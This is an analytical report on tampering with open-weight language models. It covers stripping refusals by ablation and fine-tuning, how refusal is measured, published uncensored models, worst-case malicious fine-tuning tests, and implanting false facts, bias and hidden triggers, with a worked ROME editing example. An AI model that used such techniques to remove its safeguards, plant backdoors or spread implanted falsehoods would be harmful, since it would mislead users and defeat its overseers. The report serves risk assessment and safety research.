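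According to the news report by Baptista and Chen, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Tampering undoes the training, which is the only one of these precautions contained in the weights.

### Whether newer models resist better

The developer of optimised ablation reports that directional ablation works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. Young tested this with five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. For each model and method, software tried 100 versions of the edit. Young then chose the one with the fewest apparent refusals among those that barely changed the first token of harmless answers (a KL divergence of at most 0.1). Another language model judged how many of 972 new harmful prompts the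 edited model still refused.

The table gives the refusal rate of each newer release minus that of its predecessor, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often. The figures for directional ablation are averages over several variants of the method.

| Model family | Before any edit | After directional ablation | After optimised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B to 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
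| Gemma, 27B to 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo, 32B to 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 22B to 24B | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen, 7B to 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After directional ablation, newer releases refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than older ones, so there was no uniform trend. Several of the increases are weak evidence of resistance to the edit, because the newer model already refused more before it. The newer large Qwen started 13 points higher than the older one and ended 11 points higher. The newer Mistral Small started 18 points higher and kept none of that lead.

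OLMo is the clearest case of a newer model resisting the removal of its refusals. The two releases refused almost equally often before editing, but after directional ablation the older one refused 21 per cent of prompts on average and the newer one 58 per cent. Yet optimised ablation reduced the newer model's refusals to 10.8 per cent, and a modified version that someone else had published refused only 0.7 per cent, with general ability within a point of the original's. The newer OLMo resists one family of methods under one search budget, but that does not make it hard to tamper with.

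A single failed attack can be misleading about how hard refusal is to remove. The simplest form of directional ablation barely changed Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate, which was 89.3 per cent before the edit and 90.1 per cent after it, but optimised ablation reduced the rate to 0.6 per cent. Results also depended on the prompts. After directional ablation, the newer Gemma kept 49 percentage points more refusal than its predecessor on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, but 7 points less on the 772 prompts from public test sets.

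The results also vary by chance. When Young repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random starting point, the refusal rate of the resulting model changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point increase after optimised ablation disappeared. Young ran only one search per method on the larger pairs, so some of their differences may also be due to chance. Only OLMo's increase after directional ablation exceeded both of Young's estimates of this variation.

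Most of the edited models stayed useful. Their average change on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The limit on first-token divergence did not guarantee this, because a model could start its answers just as the original would and still go wrong later. As a check, Young also adjusted one form of directional ablation for models whose normalisation lets part of the refusal direction back into the residual stream. The adjusted edit reduced refusal in Gemma-4-31B by another 20 points, but it also lowered the model's average ability by 21 points while meeting the same divergence limit.

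Young's comparison also covers only models answering without a chain of thought. Reasoning can itself lead to a refusal, so the newer models might behave differently with it switched on.

### Why refusal counts disagree

The measured share of requests a model answers depends on what counts as a refusal. The simplest method searches each response for typical refusal phrases. This takes very little compute, so automated removal software often uses it to decide which edit worked best. A judge model is slower, but it can assess the whole response.

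Keyword searches and judges can each overcount or undercount refusals. If a model gives full instructions for a fraud but ends by saying that it cannot recommend breaking the law, a keyword search may count a refusal where a judge sees compliance. If the model instead changes the subject politely, a judge may recognise a refusal that the search misses because it contains none of the listed phrases.

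Young compared the two methods on the same responses from 42 edited models. When the keyword search covered only the first 100 tokens, its average refusal rate differed from the judge's by half a point. But the rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. When the search covered the full response, it found 8.4 points more refusal than the judge, mainly because it counted warnings and disclaimers late in long answers. The gap was larger for eight modified models published by others, where the keyword search found 22.9 per cent refusal and the judge found 6.4 per cent.

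Part of any agreement between two graders is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each label 90 per cent of responses as refusals, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa between the keyword search and the judge was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Unedited models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so a keyword search works reasonably well on them. Editing appears to make those phrases a poor guide to what the model goes on to do.

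The judge's agreement with human graders is far from perfect. In earlier research that Young cites, its kappa with them was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for keyword matching. Nobody has checked its labels against human ones on edited models. A second judge model agreed with it closely (0.82), but two models with similar training could make the same mistakes. The main finding for OLMo held with the second judge, although the increase was 32 points instead of 37.

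A low refusal rate also doesn't mean every remaining response is harmful. Of the larger edited models' responses that the judge did not count as refusals, a separate classifier rated 75 per cent as harmful. The rest presumably included evasive, vague or harmless replies.

### Modified models in circulation

Many people who want a model without refusals don't need to edit one, because others have already published modified versions. In spring 2026, Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, but that count includes other labels for models without safeguards, so the two figures can't be compared to measure growth.

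Both are small next to the site's total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts that total at about 3.27 million public models in late November, which would make the labelled ones roughly 0.2 per cent. Such counts are only a rough guide to supply. They rely on uploaders' labels, so they miss unlabelled modified models, and they can count the same model several times if people publish it in different file formats. They also don't show how many people use each model.

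Some published models comply with nearly every request. The eight that Young tested refused an average of 6.4 per cent of harmful prompts. Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, tested two in a 2026 pilot study, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight. Its prompts covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. Each prompt stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to come from a researcher. The models received one text prompt at a time, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

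Models with their safeguards in place did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. Another 15 per cent began by declining or warning and then supplied the material anyway, which a keyword search can mistake for a refusal. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Removing a model's safeguards therefore makes more difference for someone who states a harmful aim openly than for someone who is prepared to lie.

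The results for the two modified models are only indicative. If the responses were spread evenly, each model gave about 90, so sampling error alone could put the 89 per cent figure off by about 6 points. Two models are also too few to represent thousands, and the compliance rates include answers regardless of whether they were accurate enough to be dangerous.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly cover a model that has only had its refusals removed, since someone may have done this for another purpose. The site's enforcement has not clarified the policy. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other modified models from the same uploader stayed up, as did models from other people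 that were openly marketed for cyberattacks. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

A rule based on the editor's purpose is hard to apply to directional ablation. The method removes refusals on many subjects at once, so the edited weights may look much the same whether the editor wanted to write malware or to avoid needless refusals. The description on the download page may be the only evidence of intent, and the uploader can reword it.

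People disagree over how much hosts should remove. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that making such models available to everyone was a different matter. The ease of removal supports his first point. His second applies most to people who lack the skill or equipment to remove safeguards themselves, particularly from large models. But Schwartz told Michigan Public that models without guardrails help people catch criminals and do cybersecurity research, and a counter-terrorism researcher said police might use them to simulate attacks. Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction laid the foundations for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

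Downloading such a model can also be risky. Faisal describes a scan of every public model on Hugging Face that found five carrying malicious content. In the largest campaign, an uploader hid a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely inside two models advertised as "uncensored". The five models had 2,428 downloads in total before Hugging Face disabled them.

There is much less evidence that people sell modified models than that they give them away. After seeing a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, the US congressman Andy Ogles spoke of "kind of the black market", but the models that Michigan Public describes are free to download. A paid market would make more sense for models too large for most people to run, because the seller would be charging more for hardware and anonymity than for removing the safety behaviour. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security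 emergency*, Saxe predicts that a "dark economy" will grow around hosted access to open-weight models near the frontier, like the existing trade in malware and stolen passwords.

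## What a model can do once its safeguards are gone

Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests, but an attacker also needs it to be capable of giving useful answers. The StrongREJECT score combines compliance and capability and uses fairly easy prompts, so it is a poor measure of how much a model could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

Testers can separate compliance from capability by changing the safeguards and keeping the underlying model the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test of a closed OpenAI model. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, received several variants, including one with no biological safeguards. An early variant without OpenAI's external filters rarely refused requests about evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards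 refused every one. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that also refused them all. If the early variant had been released for download, it would rarely have refused these requests, even before anyone tampered with it.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured it in two families of open-weight models: Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. Ideally, they would have asked realistic dangerous questions and compared the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiplied two substitutes:

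effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. The toolkit calculates it from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a tendency to refuse can't lower it. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a new set of open-ended dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

Among the Llama models, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from around 55 per cent for the smallest to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. However, the modified models answered up to 95 per cent of the dangerous biology requests, whereas the original models typically answered fewer than 5 per cent.

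Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5 to 95 per cent in both the smallest and the largest model. The small model's effective dangerous capability rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap between the safeguarded and edited versions is wider for the large model, and Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families. With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no difference between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of servers.

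The trend is more informative than the absolute scores. Each score is compliance multiplied by accuracy, so a model that complied 95 per cent of the time and guessed at random would still score 0.24. Models can raise their accuracy on WMDP-Bio with shortcuts such as picking the longest answer, so the smallest Llama's 55 per cent may reflect little real knowledge. The scores are also too high if a model answers dangerous requests less accurately than harmless exam questions.

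Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also damaged the models more than removing them by directional ablation. A judge model typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers, though larger models lost less. Ratings hardly changed after ablation. Multiple-choice accuracy did not clearly reflect the damage from fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues could not apply ablation to the 405-billion-parameter Llama, so the result for the largest model comes only from fine-tuning.

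### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals exposes what a model can already do, but an attacker with more resources could also train it to do more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other developers had reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that these refusal rates apply only to the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one.

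OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning. It imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It then played this attacker, using its own best training methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. It then trained the model further on specialist biology problems, with a web browser, and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

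OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology comparison, but used the ordinary o3 for cybersecurity because that model refused only 0.7 per cent of the time there.

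The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the estimated expert level of 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without a browser.

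Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model tested, including o3, failed completely unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

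These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

### What a worst-case test can establish

A test of this kind establishes only a minimum for what is possible, since others may get further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Their estimate is still a reasonable upper limit for 2025, because few attackers could match OpenAI's methods that year. It will become less reliable as methods improve, because the weights remain available.

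OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models but did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated their worst case. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which errs on the side of caution for the release decision. The comparison also did not measure the worst case for open models as a whole. Some of the tests had margins of error several points wide, and most used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

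Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. Attackers with millions of dollars therefore matter even if they are rare. The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release.

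Few developers appear to test their models by maliciously fine-tuning them, or at least to report doing so. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in August 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had published such tests. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported additional safety training for the open version and results that met the company's own thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention malicious fine-tuning, and refers readers to a separate model card for details. Extra safety training alone offers little reassurance, because tampering removes the behaviour it adds.

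The results for gpt-oss are weak evidence about these newer models. Cybersecurity training failed on gpt-oss mainly because the model was poor at long tasks in general, and developers have since improved models' ability to do them for ordinary commercial reasons. With a model as strong at cyberattacks as GLM-5.3, an attacker may only need to remove the refusals.

### The argument from marginal risk

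Developers often defend an open release by arguing that its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do, is small. They say that similar open models already exist and that closed models are more capable anyway. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that people can already get cheaply and easily. But they note that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so developers often assert these premises without measuring them.

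Whether a similarly capable open model exists depends on the task. In December, Amazon (2026) published scores for its new open-weight model, Ergo, and seven other open models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, four of the eight scored between 67 and 78 per cent. On a test of scientific computing work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 36 per cent, Ergo scored 21 and none of the others scored more than 6. When Kimi's developer published the model's weights, it could have pointed to several near-equals in software engineering but perhaps none in scientific computing. Neither test measures dangerous capability, which could follow either pattern.

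The lead of closed models varies in the same way. On DeepSWE, Kimi scored 77.9 per cent, higher than the 75.2 per cent scored by Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, the best open model scored 20.5 per cent and Fable scored 72.6. Any lead is also temporary. On another of Amazon's internal tests, Ergo scored well below the current closed models but above the previous generation from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

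Even a large lead for closed models supports the argument only if attackers can get past those models' safeguards. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, to estimate what someone might get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. A real user of o3 would also have faced OpenAI's filters and monitoring. A weaker model without these obstacles may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one with them.

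A release can also add harm without adding capability. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and altering these models takes substantial computing power. But Meta optimised Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, to run on two Apple desktop computers. Models with the same test scores can differ greatly in how many people can run them privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a harm that the open model's scores would not reveal.

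Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores up to 3 points above the best existing open model on some dangerous skill. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, although no release broke the rule. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so developers can justify their releases by pointing to each other's. Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their own study and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.

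Absolute risk may already have mattered in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models in OpenAI's test of tacit biological knowledge came within five points of the estimated human expert level. If existing models are already close to a dangerous level, a new model could be dangerous even if it is only slightly better than them.

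Defenders of open release can reply that the feared catastrophes have not happened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) agrees that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argues that this is not evidence of safety. That goes a little too far. Years of wide availability without a catastrophe are some evidence about the models that were available, but much weaker evidence about newer models with abilities the older ones lacked.

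### What openness offers in return

The case for release also rests on its benefits. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about an open model and study its internal workings, which an ordinary programming interface doesn't allow. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model themselves. Security teams can run an open model on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to an attack. Tse and colleagues add that open models spread the power to develop and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries.

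A fair comparison is between the extra harm of a release and its extra benefit. If a new model is so similar to existing ones that it adds little harm, it probably adds little to research or privacy either, since people could use the existing models for both. Some benefits don't require public weights. Tse and colleagues suggest that giving vetted researchers access, or letting approved users download the weights, would preserve much of the outside scrutiny at lower risk. This would do less for small companies and hobbyists who could not get approval.

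Several developers now compromise by releasing models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access through its own interface, and finally published the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports, while helping defenders prepare. The company followed this plan in November, when it offered its new model with closed weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said that the weights would follow the next week, once outside safety testing was complete.

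Releasing a model in stages lets the developer find problems while they can still withdraw it. A week may be enough to find a serious problem but is probably too short to retrain and retest the model. After the final stage, the model is as exposed to tampering as one released all at once.

### Who answers for an open model

The United States does not require a check that would settle these questions before a model is released. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of the hacking capabilities of the most advanced US models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

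The tests do not appear to cover open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption two days after the tests were finalised, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Its exact scope is unclear because the White House has kept the text private, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed. If the reports are right, the government exempts models that, unlike the ones it tests, cannot be withdrawn after release.

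The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of the documentation requirements, but not models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, says the exemption ends exactly where frontier models start. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find.

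Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, responsibility for a modified model depends largely on how much computing power the modification used. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a person who exceeds it when modifying a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

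A hospital that adapts a model to write its letters falls below the threshold, so it does not take on the duties of a major AI developer. Almost everyone who removes a model's safeguards also falls below it, because directional ablation and fine-tuning need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that trained the model. Someone who publishes an abliterated model may break other laws but will rarely count as its provider under these rules. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released.

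## Implanting false facts, bias and hidden triggers

Someone who can remove behaviour from an open-weight model can also add an implant, meaning a false belief, a bias or a triggered behaviour. The techniques come mostly from harmless efforts to update a model's outdated knowledge without retraining it for each new fact, which would be wasteful. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that still completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz instead of Friedrich Merz. A method that corrects this answer can just as easily replace a true answer with a false one.

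### A layer as a store of facts

The usual starting point is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how models store knowledge (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), their experiments linked factual recall to the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers. These blocks process each token separately, and ROME changes one matrix, W, in one of them.

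The method treats W as a store that maps keys to values. A key is the vector that goes into W, and a value is the vector that comes out and joins the residual stream. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME takes the key k* from the last token of the subject, such as "Louvre". It then searches for a value v* that would make the model give the new answer, by adjusting a trial vector step by step. The remaining task is to find a new matrix W′ that returns v* when it receives k*. ROME calculates it directly:

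W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Here Wk* is the old value, so v* − Wk* is the change the edit has to make. C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of the keys k that W receives in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number. The numerator is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Such a matrix has rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

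Multiplying both sides by k* shows that the edit works. Because C is symmetric, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* equals the denominator, so the two cancel:

W′k* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

Suppose a model places the Louvre in Paris and an editor wants it to answer "Rome". Let keys and values have two numbers each. The first number of a value counts towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The Louvre's key is k* = (1, 0), and W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so the old value is Wk* = (1, 0), or "Paris". The new value is v* = (0, 1), or "Rome", so the required change is (−1, 1).

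If the sample of ordinary text contains the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then C⁻¹k* is (2/3, −1/3) and the denominator is 2/3, so dividing the first by the second gives the row (1, −0.5). Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by this row gives the update, which has the rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Adding the update to W gives W′, which has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −0.5). For the Louvre's key, W′ returns (0, 1), which represents Rome.

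### How far a neighbouring fact moves

The new matrix also processes every other key. For a different key k, the same formula gives

W′k − Wk = s × (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Every other fact therefore moves in the same direction as the edited one, or in exactly the opposite direction, by a fraction s of the full change. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it, as measured by C⁻¹.

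Suppose the Musée d'Orsay, also in Paris, has the key (0.6, 0.8), for which the old matrix returns (1, 0). Its s is 0.2, so the new matrix returns (0.8, 0.2), which still favours Paris, though slightly less strongly. If the editor had ignored ordinary text and used the identity matrix for C, s would have been 0.6 and the output (0.4, 0.6), so the edit would have moved the museum to Rome along with the Louvre. C prevents this because the formula picks the change that returns v* for k* while altering the outputs for the sampled keys least in total.

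Meng and colleagues note that even when ROME works, it changes only one fact at a time, and each edit applies in only one direction. A model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact with the landmark first, so changing both takes two edits. If only one is edited, the model may contradict itself when a user asks about the fact the other way round.

A later method, MEMIT, writes many facts in one calculation and spreads the changes over several layers. Because several new facts have to be stored in the same matrix, it calculates the change that best fits the new and old facts together, and no longer requires each key to return exactly its new value.

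Null-space methods such as AlphaEdit protect old facts more strictly by allowing only updates that give zero when multiplied by a set of protected keys. If the Orsay key is protected in the toy example, the row in the update must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), as (1, −0.75) is. The edit still places the Louvre in Rome, and the output for the Musée d'Orsay stays at exactly (1, 0). However, the unprotected key (0, 1) now shifts by three-quarters of the full change, compared with half under ROME. In a real model, the protected keys have some component in nearly every direction, so AlphaEdit uses directions in which those components are very small. Neither method removes the risk that many edits in a row will damage the model.

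### Falsehoods and bias

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested whether someone could use editing methods to spread misinformation. They edited false claims into five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some concerned common knowledge, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and others used specialist terms from fields such as medicine and geology. They then asked the models about each claim with a standard question, a rephrased one, and one that used another name for the subject ("immunizations" instead of "vaccines").

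The table shows how often each model gave the false answer after an edit with ROME, as a percentage. Before editing, no model gave it more than 12 per cent of the time.

| Model | Common claim, standard question | Reworded | Other name | Specialist claim, standard question | Reworded | Other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
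| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |
| Alpaca-7B | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common falsehoods are easier to implant, but for the standard question this holds in only three of the five models. More consistently, an edit weakens as the question moves away from its original wording. For specialist claims, it often fails when the question uses another name for the subject. An edit that changes the answer to "What do vaccines contain?" may leave much of what the model associates with immunisation unchanged.

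Fine-tuning a single layer on the false claim gave more variable results. It was about as effective as ROME on Llama-3-8B, where the common claims scored 88 per cent, but reached only 29 per cent on the older Mistral. The highest scores mostly came from a third method, which states the falsehood in the prompt. Those scores show how readily models accept claims in a prompt, but they don't measure the effect of tampering, because this method leaves the model unchanged.

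Chen and colleagues also implanted single biased sentences, such as one that linked poor performance in mathematics to women. They then described a girl and a boy without indicating which one performed poorly, and asked the model for the poor performer's gender. After editing with ROME, Llama-3-8B gave the biased answer 92 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent. For sentences about race, the figure rose from 15 to 100 per cent. These tests were small, as the percentages are consistent with 25 questions on gender and 27 on race.

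After an edit that implanted one biased sentence about gender, Llama-3-8B also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic effect on fairness, but the model may only have become more willing to guess. Their test counts "unknown" as the unbiased answer, and the edit trains the model not to say "unknown" in one case. If this made the model guess more in general, it would score as more biased on every subject without having acquired any new prejudice, though users would still get worse answers.

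A single edit hardly changed a model's general ability. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to implant misinformation in Llama-3-8B, its average score on a test of yes-or-no questions went from 62.4 to 61.1 per cent, and on a test of factual questions from 35.8 to 35.2. Edits that corrected a model's mistakes had similarly small effects, so an evaluator could not use these scores to tell harmful edits from useful ones. This is unsurprising, since even a benchmark with thousands of questions is unlikely to include the one fact that someone has changed.

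Their mathematics result is less informative because the scoring appears to have been lenient. The unedited model scored 99.6 per cent, which is implausibly high for a model of its size and generation, and the test may not detect damage if nearly every answer counts as correct.

### Behaviour behind a trigger

A trigger is an input pattern that switches on an implanted behaviour. In ROME's terms, the pattern supplies the key and the value produces the behaviour. Without the pattern, the model behaves much as it did before the edit.

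Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans. An attacker who has implanted a trigger could get any application approved by including certain words in it, while other applicants noticed nothing unusual. The paper reviews experiments in which researchers implanted triggered behaviour through direct edits in about two minutes, with little effect on ordinary performance. The behaviour persisted after further fine-tuning, so a company that adapts a downloaded model to its own work can't assume that this will remove implanted behaviour.

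Triggered behaviour is harder to test for than a false fact. A tester who suspects that a model gives false information about vaccines can ask it about vaccines, but finding a trigger means guessing both the pattern and what it does, and the tester may have no reason to think of either.

### How strong the case against editing is

In a position paper, Youssef and colleagues argue that the risks of editing have been overlooked. Editing tools are free and easy to use, and most need only one example for each fact. One tool, MEMIT, changed ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama in under three minutes. Edits leave general performance largely intact. Anyone can upload a modified model to sites such as Hugging Face, which do not check that the changes match the description. An uploader could therefore offer a model that really is better at summarising news but also has an undisclosed political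 slant. Users who notice a false answer will probably assume it is an ordinary AI mistake.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that some researchers have found that edits can make a model collapse, but others have since fixed several of these failures. The second is that most people use closed models, but journalists and organisations with sensitive data often prefer to run their own, and what they publish reaches other people. The third is that unedited models already produce bias and falsehoods, but an edit can be more targeted and may not show the systematic patterns that detection tools look for.

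The last two answers are reasonable, but the claim that editing works very well rests on weak evidence. The paper cites a 99.8 per cent success rate for ROME on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and 88.1 per cent on reworded questions. Chen and colleagues mostly got far lower results on newer models. The malicious uses that the paper lists come from research experiments, not from attacks on real users. The attacker in the largest campaign that Faisal describes used ordinary malware instead, which is a more direct way to harm whoever downloads a model. A malware scan would not find false beliefs implanted in a model, so some could be circulating unnoticed, but this does not show that any are.

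Fine-tuning can also implant false facts, but according to the paper it needs hundreds or thousands of examples, while an edit needs one. This difference matters less now that a language model can write the examples, and fine-tuning on them can implant a belief more thoroughly than an edit does.

### Training on invented documents

Anthropic researchers described synthetic document fine-tuning in April 2025. The trainer has a language model write many varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as established fact. The trainer then trains the target model to predict the next token in these documents, as in pretraining. The documents don't need to tell the model to believe the claim.

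The method's main users so far are safety researchers. They can try to make a model believe nobody is watching, to see how it would act. They also build models with known flaws to check whether auditors can find the flaws. Others have tried using the method as a safeguard, by replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible errors, though O'Brien and colleagues failed when they tried to implant false biology.

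In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Another was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C).

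The comparison tested whether models used a claim when the task didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents and prompted models both usually gave answers consistent with the false temperature. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without its consequences.

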